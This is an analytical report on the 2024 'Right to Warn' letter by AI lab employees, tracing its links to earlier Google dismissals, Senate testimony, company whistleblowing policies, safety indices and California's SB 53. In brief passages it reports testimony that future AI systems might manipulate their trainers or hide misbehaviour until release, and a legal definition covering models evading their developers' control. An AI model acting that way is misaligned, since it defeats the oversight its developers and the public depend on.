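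It also helped that so many people signed the earlier letter supporting Gebru: almost 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,300 others, according to Brown. A company can't easily punish 2,700 people, but OpenAI could have made life difficult for the four current employees who signed in 2024 if it had known who they were.

The two letters also addressed different kinds of silencing. The Google employees were worried about companies editing or blocking research before publication, and the 2024 signers about confidentiality agreements and equity. The four principles would therefore have only partly covered the Google cases. Principle 3 would probably have covered Gebru's paper, which criticised a technology and, judging by Dean's stated objections, revealed no trade secret. But principle 1 rules out retaliation through vested equity and doesn't mention dismissal, and Mitchell's email about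 sexism and discrimination at Google might not have counted as "risk-related".

Gebru's own proposals would have covered Mitchell's email better. At a conference in 2021 she asked for whistleblower protection, anti-discrimination laws and stronger labour laws. She argued that people from marginalised groups are often the first to see how a system could hurt people like them, so a company that drives them out also loses their warnings. She wanted labour law to let AI researchers organise against work they thought was going wrong. The 2024 signers didn't ask for anti-discrimination laws or stronger labour laws. They wanted to protect people who already had a warning to give, while Gebru was also concerned with who is in a position to notice the problem.

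The signers' remark that they were "not the first to encounter or speak about these issues" comes immediately after a sentence about the history of retaliation in the industry, so it could easily refer to Gebru and Mitchell. But the signers didn't cite the 2021 letter, even though it contained much the same complaint about whistleblower law. A citation would have been easy to add and might have won them some goodwill among AI ethics researchers.

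When Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, Whittaker criticized him in Fast Company, saying he "didn't really show up" when Gebru, Mitchell and others were taking real risks much earlier in their careers. Hinton endorsed the Right to Warn letter a year later.

### Responses to the 2024 letter

Mitchell gave the fullest response of any AI ethics researcher. By 2024 she was chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. In Fast Company's *OpenAI insiders' latest open letter is a warning against AI*, she admitted that she was tired of open letters and had declined to sign several she agreed with, partly because they were "blurring together".

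She made an exception for this one because it was about accountability inside the companies. She said large coalitions tend to produce vague letters because everyone has to be comfortable with the wording, but she didn't find this one "particularly wishy-washy". She saw the signers as workers who have less power than their employers and write to the public when they have run out of other options.

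She praised the demand for accountability, but the article doesn't report what she thought of the list of risks, or whether she would let employees disclose confidential information, as principle 4 does. Her comment about wording is generous, since many of the letter's important terms are undefined. But if the letter is mainly a protest by workers, as she thought, it matters less that it contained few specific revelations.

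Fast Company noted that an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI employees had earlier helped Altman get his job back. Those employees could threaten to resign, but most of the 2024 signers had already left.

Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University who directs a centre on the safety of machine intelligence, was much less impressed. In *The Open Letter*, he said he had expected warnings about bias, misinformation and loss of control but found a complaint about contracts. He called this "baffling". He was moved by the wish to protect people who speak out, but he wanted the signers to speak out themselves first and suggested they write books.

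Hammond underestimated what the contracts prohibited. A book based on inside knowledge would breach a confidentiality agreement just as an interview would. He also treated the signers as former employees, although five still had jobs to lose, and he overlooked what Kokotajlo had already risked. His complaint is fairer as a criticism of the signers' priorities. They had named inequality and misinformation as risks and could have discussed well-documented examples without revealing anything confidential.

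Beyond these two, few responses are on record. Gebru and Whittaker don't appear to have commented publicly on the 2024 letter. Neither do Emily Bender, a linguist who wrote the Stochastic Parrots paper with Gebru and Mitchell, or Deborah Raji, who studies how outsiders can audit algorithms. They may have commented in posts or talks that attracted little notice.

Their silence doesn't show that they rejected the letter. Mitchell's fatigue shows that a researcher can agree with a letter and still stay away from it, and reporters may not have asked the others. Bender had criticised the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023, but for a reason that hardly applies to the later letter's demands. In a tweet quoted in Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023), she wanted people to worry about the "real harms" that corporations were doing in the name of AI, and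 not about Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. She might have disliked the 2024 letter's mention of extinction but still wanted the signers' employers to be held accountable for their actions.

### The Senate hearing of September 2024

Saunders and Mitchell both testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 17 September 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) page lists Mitchell as a former Google research scientist. The other witnesses were David Evan Harris, who had worked on election integrity and responsible AI at Meta, and Helen Toner. What Saunders and Mitchell asked for is more informative than their joint appearance, which isn't evidence of an alliance because the subcommittee chose the panel.

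In his written testimony, Saunders asked for a clear point of contact for insiders, legal protection for whistleblowers, and outside testing of AI systems before and after release. He also supported an independent oversight body and mandatory transparency. Mitchell's longer list included research funding, documentation of foreseeable harms, proof that systems treat different groups fairly, labels on AI-generated media, payment for creators whose work companies use, and a way for people to seek redress when AI harms them. Saunders mentioned few of these in his testimony, and Mitchell said little in hers about his concerns over stolen models and biological weapons.

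Their views were closest on whistleblowing. In Hendrix's (2024) *Transcript* of the hearing, Saunders says employees don't know which part of government would understand their concern and could act on it. Mitchell had faced a more basic version of this problem. She had taught herself when whistleblowing would breach a confidentiality agreement, and she wished there had been an agency she could call with a hypothetical question. She thought companies might have to explain whistleblowing to new staff at orientation. Otherwise, she said, "it's you and you alone" against a company with plenty of money and lawyers.

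Saunders and Mitchell saw different weaknesses in the law. Saunders wanted it to protect people who suspect a harm or risk to society, even if no law has been broken. Mitchell pointed out in her *Written Testimony* (2024) that employers can easily retaliate and then claim another reason, especially since most American employees work "at will" and can be fired without one. As far as she understood, this made existing protections "virtually meaningless". Google, for example, gave a reason for her own dismissal that had nothing to do with criticism. An effective statute would need to address both problems, because an employee would need the law to cover her disclosure and a way to prove she was fired for it.

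Mitchell also wanted employees to be able to report "false public information" to a government-supported body. This would help someone like Ben in the earlier example, whose company promised a bioweapons test and then skipped it.

Her most direct comment on the two communities' dispute over whether current harms or existential risk should come first was that "the solutions are largely the same". She based this on how models learn. A model trained on pictures of children can probably generate pictures of children, and a model is most likely to activate weapons while lying about it if its training data contains something similar. Researchers should therefore test which data leads to which behaviour, under controlled conditions and in small steps as models grow. The results would help predict discrimination as well as catastrophe.

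This is convincing for dangers with a clear counterpart in the data, such as instructions for making bombs, but less so for the risks that worried Saunders most. He told the senators that future systems might find novel ways to manipulate the people training them, or hide misbehaviour until after release. Mitchell acknowledged that researchers disagree about whether a model can do things without similar content in its training data. If it can, studying the data won't be enough.

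The witnesses agreed more about how companies treat the people responsible for preventing harm. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, read out Jan Leike's criticism of OpenAI's priorities and asked whether they shared it. Saunders, who had worked under Leike, answered by describing the dangers of future models, such as helping novices make biological weapons. Mitchell agreed with Leike for a different reason. She said teams working on responsible AI are usually "left out of the room" when companies make important decisions.

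She added that people who prevent harm are promoted slowly, because they can't prove that a disaster would otherwise have happened, so they seldom become the leaders who set a company's norms. Saunders described how a company first promises customers a release date, then works out how much safety testing it can fit in. Both complaints are about the same incentives, and they apply to neglected tests for bias as well as for bioweapons.

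### The letter on OpenAI's restructuring

In April 2025, members of both communities signed the same letter. Not for Private Gain (2025), signed by more than 30 people, urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop a planned OpenAI restructuring that would end its nonprofit's control of the business. According to Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, the signatories included nine former OpenAI employees as well as Hinton, Russell, Lessig and Mitchell. Hilton and Kokotajlo, who had signed the 2024 letter, also signed this one, as did Gretchen Krueger, who had warned in 2024 about companies dividing their critics.

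Their argument was mostly legal. OpenAI's nonprofit has a charitable purpose, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and its directors owe a duty to the public as its beneficiaries. The signers argued that giving up the nonprofit's control over AGI would violate that duty. The attorneys general oversee charities on the public's behalf, so they would also lose much of their authority over OpenAI if the nonprofit gave up control. Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure* reports that a separate coalition of over 50 California nonprofit leaders wanted the charity to receive adequate compensation, whereas the signers of the April letter thought no amount would be enough.

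Kokotajlo and Hilton were now defending one of the "bespoke structures of corporate governance" that the 2024 letter had dismissed as insufficient. They had not necessarily changed their minds, since a weak safeguard can still be worth keeping, especially if it gives public officials power over a company. OpenAI also had the kind of financial incentive the 2024 signers had described. NBC DFW reported that it could lose up to $10 billion of a $40 billion funding round if it didn't restructure by the end of the year.

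OpenAI answered that its nonprofit would become stronger and that its business would be a public benefit corporation like Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". The group replied that none of the former OpenAI employees who signed the letter worked at Anthropic.

The restructuring went ahead in some form, under agreements with both attorneys general. Not for Private Gain's *November update* set out five indicators for judging over the following year whether OpenAI was taking its charitable mission seriously.

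Mitchell's signature is the best evidence that people who disagree about risk can unite over accountability. She had told the Senate that "general purpose" AI was "a myth (or a way of not being clear)", yet she signed a letter about who should control artificial general intelligence. These positions are consistent because a charity's duties to the public don't depend on whether AGI is near or even possible.

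Mitchell's support doesn't show that AI ethics researchers in general agreed, though. She praised the 2024 letter, testified with Saunders and signed in 2025, but there is no comparable record for Gebru, Bender or Whittaker. Mitchell had also lost her job in a dispute with an AI company, so she may have been unusually ready to side with other employees.

The 2024 signers and the Google employees of 2021 also sought different kinds of accountability. The signers wanted warnings to reach boards, regulators, independent experts and, if necessary, the public. The Google employees wanted organised workers to hold the company to account, with support from social movements and outside researchers. A competent regulator that acted on confidential warnings might satisfy many people in AI safety. Gebru would probably want more, since she said in 2021 that developers should start from the needs of the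 most marginalised people when deciding what to build.

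## What the AI companies changed after the letter

By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had put parts of the letter's first two principles in writing. Google DeepMind had published much less. None of the three appears to have accepted principle 4, under which an employee could disclose confidential information publicly once other processes had failed.

| Principle | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
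|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No ban on risk-related criticism | Dropped its standard exit terms in May 2024 | Renounced such terms in July 2024; its current promise covers public safety concerns | No public promise known |
| 2. Anonymous process | Hotline since spring 2024; compliance staff decide what reaches the board | Anonymous channel for breaches of its own safety policy; quarterly updates to the board | Channels in Google's Code of Conduct; no separate public policy as of January 2026 |
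| 3. Open criticism | Encourages internal debate; treats leaks as misconduct | Allows public safety concerns; no stated exception to confidentiality | No public promise known |
| 4. No retaliation for public disclosure | Refused, except where the law protects it | No promise known | No promise known |

### Promises about criticism

OpenAI had given up its non-disparagement terms before the letter appeared. Anthropic publicly renounced such clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025). Anthropic's current commitment, in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (effective 8 July 2026), is not to impose non-disparagement obligations on employees, job candidates or former employees in a way that could discourage them from publicly raising safety concerns about the company.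 If it does use a non-disparagement clause, the people bound by it may still raise safety concerns and disclose that the clause exists. Under such terms, Jeremy Schlatter would not have had doubts about mentioning his old OpenAI agreement.

Anthropic could still forbid other kinds of criticism, and it doesn't define "safety concerns". Because the policy deals with catastrophic risks, an employee who thought a product discriminated against disabled people couldn't be sure that the promise covered her. The promise would also be easier to take back than one in a signed contract, because Anthropic can revise the policy as long as it publishes the new version by the day it takes effect. It has revised the policy eight times since 2023.

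OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated 12 January 2026, defines retaliation as any adverse action against someone for using their rights under the policy, from dismissal to deliberate isolation. The definition doesn't mention vested equity or share sales, although OpenAI had used both to pressure departing staff. The policy also applies only to people who currently work for the company in some capacity, though an appendix on EU law extends it to former employees. The signers had wanted a process open to former employees everywhere.

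Meta continued to enforce a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director who had published a book critical of the company. Louise Haigh, a British member of parliament, said that Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 fine each time she broke an order not to disparage Meta. Meta responded that she had signed the agreement voluntarily.

### Hotlines and the people behind them

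OpenAI's anonymous Integrity Line began shortly before the letter, in April 2024 according to OpenAI (2026), though Kwon had told senators it began in March. In October 2024 the company published the first version of its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), which was three pages long and mainly about misconduct. The 2026 version has 13 pages and a separate category for AI safety concerns, defined as good-faith concerns that OpenAI's technology "could pose a risk of harm to our customers, third parties or society". The examples include biased outputs, misinformation and breaches of the Preparedness Framework. This category is about as broad as the letter's list of risks, and clearer than the term "risk-related", which the signers did not define.

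OpenAI's procedure for handling these concerns is weaker than its definition of them. When someone reports misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days, the same period that Saunders gave his fictional AICorp. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit project that supports AI insiders, counted these deadlines among the policy's main improvements. But OpenAI sets no such deadlines for safety concerns. When an employee raises one, the compliance team consults experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can then close the matter or pass it to senior leaders, the company's Safety Advisory Group or a board committee. OpenAI says that this is not a formal investigation.

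Suppose Ben, who discovered the skipped bioweapons test in the earlier example, worked at OpenAI in 2026. If someone had deliberately skipped the test in breach of company policy, that would count as misconduct, and the company would investigate. If his managers had decided in good faith that the test was unnecessary, the compliance team could tell him that the appropriate people had made a decision. AIWI found no way for him to appeal or to take the matter directly to the board committee. Even the Safety Advisory Group might not be able to help, because the company's leaders can override it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends removing that power.

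OpenAI also says it has no access to metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter. The signers had asked for "verifiably" anonymous reporting, but OpenAI does not mention any outside check in its policy.

In July 2026, Anthropic described three channels on its Transparency Hub: an emergency system for harmful uses of its products, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and a channel for reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. It explicitly offers anonymity only for the last. An employee worried about a risk that the policy permits would therefore have to rely on more general promises of confidentiality.

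Anthropic published the rules for its anonymous reporting channel in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the company's scaling policy, or to Anthropic's president if they concerned that officer. Under the July 2026 version of the scaling policy, staff can choose between recipients, a board member receives any report about the officer, and the board gets quarterly updates on all reports, whether or not they proved correct. AIWI found no comparable commitment to regular board updates at OpenAI.

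Anthropic also shares unredacted reports on its models' risks with at least 200 employees and expects them to speak up if the public version leaves out too much. The signers imagined a similar role for insiders. An employee who noticed a serious omission could object internally, but the policy doesn't clearly allow her to tell the public what was missing.

Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy of its own in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Google's Code of Conduct did describe reporting channels and prohibit retaliation, for both employees and contracted staff. In a survey, the company gave the institute further details about confidentiality and the timing of investigations.

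None of the three companies appears to have set up a way for staff to raise concerns with the "appropriate independent organization" in principle 2. OpenAI does tell staff that they may contact government agencies without informing the company first, including to report potentially catastrophic safety issues to California's attorney general. State law now requires some of these channels.

### Going to the public

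OpenAI has been much firmer about disclosures to anyone other than a public authority. In its January 2026 announcement, it distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which its confidentiality agreements still forbid unless the law protects the disclosure. The policy itself is stricter and lists any unauthorised disclosure of confidential information as misconduct, "including media leaks", whether or not the information is a trade secret. An employee who revealed the kind of internal remark that Saunders wanted principle 3 to cover could therefore be disciplined, and OpenAI asks colleagues to report such disclosures.

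The appendix for EU staff describes stronger protections, which come from European law. It explains that the law may protect a public disclosure if earlier reports brought no appropriate action or if the public is in imminent danger. These conditions resemble principle 4, though they apply to breaches of EU law rather than to risks in general. OpenAI can evidently operate with such a rule for part of its workforce, which weakens the argument that any right to go public would make confidential work impossible.

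### What the scores measure

AIWI began a campaign in July 2025 to persuade AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. According to its announcement, *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, five of the six companies it targeted had not published theirs. In survey answers from that autumn, collected in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Anthropic and xAI confirmed that they had policies but kept them private. Anthropic published its policy in December, which reduced AIWI's count to four. AIWI wrote that Anthropic was the first to publish without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That seems a little generous, since Anthropic published a compliance framework for California's new AI law the same month.

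AIWI calls publication "Level 1" transparency. A company reaches Level 2 by also publishing data on how its system is used and what happens to the people who use it, such as the number of reports, the share made anonymously and the rate of retaliation. No AI company had done so by December 2025, although Anthropic had informally shared some figures with METR. These numbers would need careful interpretation, because a company that receives few reports may have few problems or may have employees who are afraid to report them.

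AIWI also compared the 2024 version of OpenAI's policy with international standards and sent the company 13 recommendations. In January 2026 it found that the new version at least partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI said it had started revising the policy before it received the recommendations, so AIWI's influence is hard to judge. AIWI was still unsure whether the promise not to retaliate was legally enforceable and how independent the compliance team was. Enforceability matters because, as Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out, most OpenAI staff work at will and could lose lucrative future payouts if the company dismissed them.

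AIWI warns insiders to get legal advice before using a company hotline. It reports that 95 per cent of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had reported internally first. But by its count, 75 per cent of successful SEC whistleblowers had also done so, so most retaliation cases would come from this group even if internal reporting carried no extra risk. The difference between the figures suggests some added danger, but the two percentages describe different groups of people, so they can't show how much.

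In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies for *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They used 65 weighted criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Under risk governance, they looked for a "speak-up culture", among other things. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The median for governance was 20 per cent, but a company could have scored 75 per cent by matching the best of its peers on every governance criterion.

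Their method rewards promises made in the framework itself. This may favour Anthropic, whose framework includes its reporting channel and its promise about non-disparagement, over OpenAI, which has a separate policy. The researchers also acknowledge that they scored whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that companies may not keep them.

The Future of Life Institute's index is meant to cover practice as well as promises. For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected public evidence and survey answers on nine companies up to 3 June, covering 37 indicators. Seven experts, including Stuart Russell, who had endorsed the 2024 letter, then graded each company in six areas. For governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-, while xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Three of the four indicators in this area concern whistleblowing,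 and the fourth concerns company structure. The experts chose their own weights and the institute published only averages, so outsiders cannot tell how much of Anthropic's B reflects its treatment of whistleblowers.

The track record indicator is useful mainly when something has gone wrong in public. The institute's reviewers considered Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable, but thought the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The November 2025 evidence included no publicly reported retaliation at OpenAI or Anthropic since the summer, and none at all at DeepSeek, though few people would conclude from this that DeepSeek's employees feel free to speak. Effective retaliation is the easiest to miss because it keeps the victims and their colleagues quiet.

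Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) distinguishes documents about how a company intends to govern itself from evidence of what its staff do, such as interviews. It notes that employees sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they hadn't reported to senior managers, though others may censor themselves. Anthropic has promised to commission a review of its main procedural commitments about once a year. The reviewer could check whether the board received its quarterly updates, but finding out who was too worried to submit a report would take conversations with staff who trusted the reviewer.

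### A dismissal at OpenAI

In January 2026, the month it published its new policy, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president who led its product policy team. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that she had objected to a planned "adult mode", which would allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT. She feared that it would harm some users and doubted that OpenAI could keep the material away from teenagers. According to the newspaper, the company told her the reason for her dismissal was sex discrimination against a male colleague. Beiermeister said the accusation was false. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

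Her objections fit OpenAI's definition of an AI safety concern fairly well, so the policy as written protects people who do what she did. But the company also says that retaliation "does not include honest feedback or performance management", and it would presumably exclude discipline for discrimination too. The dispute is therefore about OpenAI's motive, which the policy's definitions can't settle.

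The order of events is weak evidence of retaliation. Senior policy staff object to products as part of their job, so any who are dismissed, for whatever reason, will usually have objected to something recently. But Margaret Mitchell had warned the Senate that employers can easily disguise retaliation, and a complaint from a colleague would provide a pretext. OpenAI might also have taken the complaint seriously and still treated the executive it dismissed more harshly than one who had supported the launch.

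To judge whether the dismissal was retaliation, an outsider would need to know when the company first considered dismissing her, whether the people who decided knew about her objections, and how it had treated similar complaints against others. OpenAI holds most of those records. It has a legitimate reason to keep them private, since the colleague who complained also deserves confidentiality. AIWI also noted that the policy doesn't rule out using legal privilege to withhold discussions of an investigation. The public record therefore doesn't support a finding of retaliation or the company's assurance that there was none. Outsiders had much the same difficulty judging Google's dismissal of Mitchell and OpenAI's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner.

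### Pacing the Frontier

Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that more than 1,200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. *A Right to Warn* had drawn thirteen signers two years earlier. The new letter asked the US government to help prepare a plan for slowing AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

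Some of this difference is probably real progress. Employees can now say in public that their industry may need to slow down, and they are less likely to lose their savings for it because non-disparagement terms have been removed. Being part of a large group also protected them, as it had protected Gebru's supporters at Google.

The letter asked for something the employers had already said they wanted. According to the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. These offers depended on well-resourced competitors in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under verifiable terms. A government plan would help create those conditions, and employees could ask for one without accusing their employers or revealing company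 secrets. The index also records that all three companies had weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause on their own over the same period. A letter demanding that they restore those promises would have tested their tolerance more.

"Pacing the Frontier" therefore shows that employees can safely say something their employers agree with. It provides weak evidence about principles 1 and 3, and none about principle 4. Stronger evidence would be an employee who published an unwelcome but accurate account of a skipped test and kept her job and equity.

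Disputes over government contracts at Google come closer to such a test, because the employees opposed something the company was being paid to do. *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes an employee's attempt to get Google to stop supplying the Department of Homeland Security. In February 2026 he raised this with Jeff Dean, who suggested writing directly to the chief executives of Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, and he did so as "a concerned employee". This was unusually open access to senior management. Yet Transformer's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind Pentagon deal then quit*, a former employee's essay about a classified military contract, concludes that the final deal made "zero binding concessions" to the staff who had objected.

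## Whistleblower laws and bills since the letter

A company can change a voluntary policy at any time, and employees can do little about it. California passed a whistleblower law for frontier AI in September 2025. Since August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act. A bill to protect AI employees across the United States has been before Congress since May 2025.

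### The letter's route into California law

When the letter appeared, California's legislature was already working on a frontier AI bill, SB 1047. It would have let employees tell the attorney general or the labor commissioner about any model capable of causing critical harm. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), legislators expanded these protections after an Assembly committee recommended it in June, shortly after the letter and Vox's report on OpenAI's exit agreements. The order of events doesn't show whether either persuaded the committee. Kokotajlo and Saunders cited the letter when they argued for the bill that August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September for reasons other than its whistleblower protections, mainly that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

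Newsom then commissioned a group of academics to advise the state. Their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, is the best evidence that the letter had any influence on legislation. It cites the letter at the start of its section on whistleblowers, then notes that a company could release a model without following its own safety policy, which would clearly be risky but might not be illegal. It suggests that lawmakers consider protecting people who report such conduct. The signers had also complained that whistleblower law didn't cover risks like this, but the report bases the point on a survey of existing protections, not on the letter.

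In a footnote, the report deliberately avoids discussing how whistleblower protections would interact with non-disclosure agreements, the signers' other main complaint. Its contributors came from both sides of the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety. Deborah Raji, who doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the letter, belonged to the writing group, while Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig reviewed a draft. Contributors had different roles, so Raji may not have worked on the passage that cites the letter.

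California's next bill, SB 53, drew on the report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), quotes the passage about lawful risks and adds that the bill "takes these recommendations into account". The law's findings also mention the report and call whistleblower protections a key tool for transparency.

But the report can't be the only source of these provisions. Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047, put whistleblower protections into SB 53 months before the final report came out. The California Senate Judiciary Committee already called the need for stronger protections "clear" in its analysis of an early version of the bill. The documents therefore show that the letter contributed to a recommendation that lawmakers used, but not that the law would have been different without it.

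In *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, its comments on an earlier draft of the bill, the AI Whistleblower Initiative asked lawmakers to protect employees who go public when a case is urgent or the responsible people have handled it badly. It cited the right to warn and the EU's whistleblower directive as precedents. The final law does not include this protection.

### What SB 53 protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), signed on 29 September 2025, took effect at the start of 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A developer whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million is a "large frontier developer" and has additional duties.

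It is not always clear which companies meet the computing threshold. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI as the only large one. Companies often keep their training figures secret, so the true number was probably higher. Anthropic had published a compliance framework for the law a month earlier.

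The new protections apply mainly to "covered employees", who are responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting that a catastrophic risk from its work poses a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. They can report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. They are protected if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, even if no one has broken a law.

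The definition of catastrophic risk is much narrower than the letter's list. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and a single incident must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
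- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The law therefore covers loss of control but not inequality, manipulation or misinformation. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the definition excludes a human-directed cyberattack of any scale. The definition also excludes a model that might kill hundreds of people in separate incidents. On a literal reading, an expected 49 deaths would be too few to qualify. New York's whistleblower law, by comparison, can cover a serious danger to one person.

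An employee would also struggle to estimate such numbers before anything has happened. She doesn't have to be right, but she needs reasonable grounds for thinking the danger is large enough. A cautious person might wait for better evidence, which could arrive too late.

It is unclear how many people count as covered employees, and the courts may have to decide. The term might include only the team that works on catastrophic risks. But stealing a model can be a critical safety incident, so the term might also include everyone with some responsibility for information security.

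SB 53 makes a bigger difference to reports of broken promises. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about these risks or how it manages them, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Breaking a published safety commitment can therefore be illegal, so section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects any employee who reports it to the government or a manager, even if she doesn't work on safety and can't show that anyone might die. An employee who found OpenAI breaking its Preparedness Framework, the case that worried Jacob Hilton in 2024, could now probably tell the attorney general.

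### The anonymous channel and the remedies

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a "reasonable" way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. Anyone who uses it receives a monthly update on the investigation and the company's response. Officers and directors see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except for anyone accused of wrongdoing in the report. This gives legal force to part of the letter's second principle. But the law doesn't require the independent organisation the signers wanted, or any outside check that the channel is anonymous.

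The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 does not forbid a company from trying to identify who made a report. It also notes that an employee can use the reporting channel if she acts in good faith, but is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause to believe what she reports. An employee with an honest but weakly supported worry could therefore use the channel correctly, lose her anonymity, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished her.

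The institute also worries that reports to the attorney general aren't guaranteed confidentiality. This seems a little too pessimistic. Covered employees may use the state's whistleblower hotline, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says officials must keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review. SB 53 also exempts employees' reports from public records requests.

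The law also bars frontier developers from making or enforcing agreements that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. A covered employee can therefore tell the attorney general about a catastrophic risk despite a confidentiality agreement, but the agreement can still bar her from telling a newspaper.

If a company dismissed a covered employee two weeks after she warned the attorney general about a model, she would have to show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company would then need "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway, for legitimate and independent reasons. This partly addresses Margaret Mitchell's concern that employers can hide retaliation behind a pretext. The employee still has to connect the dismissal to her report, but she doesn't have to disprove every other explanation.

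She could also ask a court for a temporary order against the company while the case continues. The judge must consider whether the retaliation would make her colleagues afraid to speak up, and the company can't suspend the order simply by appealing. If she wins, the court may make the company pay her lawyers.

The weakest part is the public penalty. The labor commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for a whistleblower violation, while a large developer that breaks its published framework faces up to $1 million. Both fines are small for a company with revenue above $500 million. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also criticises the lack of compensatory and punitive damages. The new section doesn't mention either kind, but it preserves remedies under other state laws, and the Institute for Law & AI expects that a successful lawsuit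 could bring damages.

### The charge of an illusion

Much of the criticism concerns changes made in the last weeks before the bill passed. On 5 September 2025 legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower section. Frontier AI companies often hire contractors to evaluate models or attack them in search of weaknesses, so the change excluded some of the people most likely to find a dangerous capability. Other changes cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits, and limited some categories of critical safety incident to cases where harm had already occurred. The committee discussed the new version six days later and warned that some of the bill's supporters and opponents might not have had time to update their positions.

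*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) argued that the late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. When the San Francisco Public Press, which published the article, asked Wiener why the bill had changed, he said he couldn't recall the details. His office wouldn't name the people or organisations involved. Letters in the legislature's files show that opponents had strongly objected to the early whistleblower provisions, but the newspaper couldn't establish who had secured the changes.

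The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objected that SB 53 "rewrites California's already robust whistleblower protections for just one industry". They argued that existing law draws a clear line by protecting reports of illegal conduct, whereas researchers may reasonably disagree about what is dangerous. They also claimed, wrongly, that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act already protects people who report substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. The act protects reports of fraud and breaches of securities rules.

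Their objection to vagueness is stronger, but it doesn't justify leaving the old law unchanged. Unclear wording hurts employees too, and more precise language or official guidance could help both sides. A law covering only illegal conduct would be clearer mainly because it would leave out most of the risks that concerned the signers.

The bill's defenders argued for it before Winshell's article appeared and mostly discussed the law as a whole. Anthropic told legislators that the bill provided "clear whistleblower protections" for reports of both violations and substantial dangers. In a statement from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, Stuart Russell, who had endorsed the 2024 letter, complained that AI companies faced "fewer legal requirements" than sandwich shops and urged Newsom to sign. Neither he nor Anthropic defended the removal of contractors.

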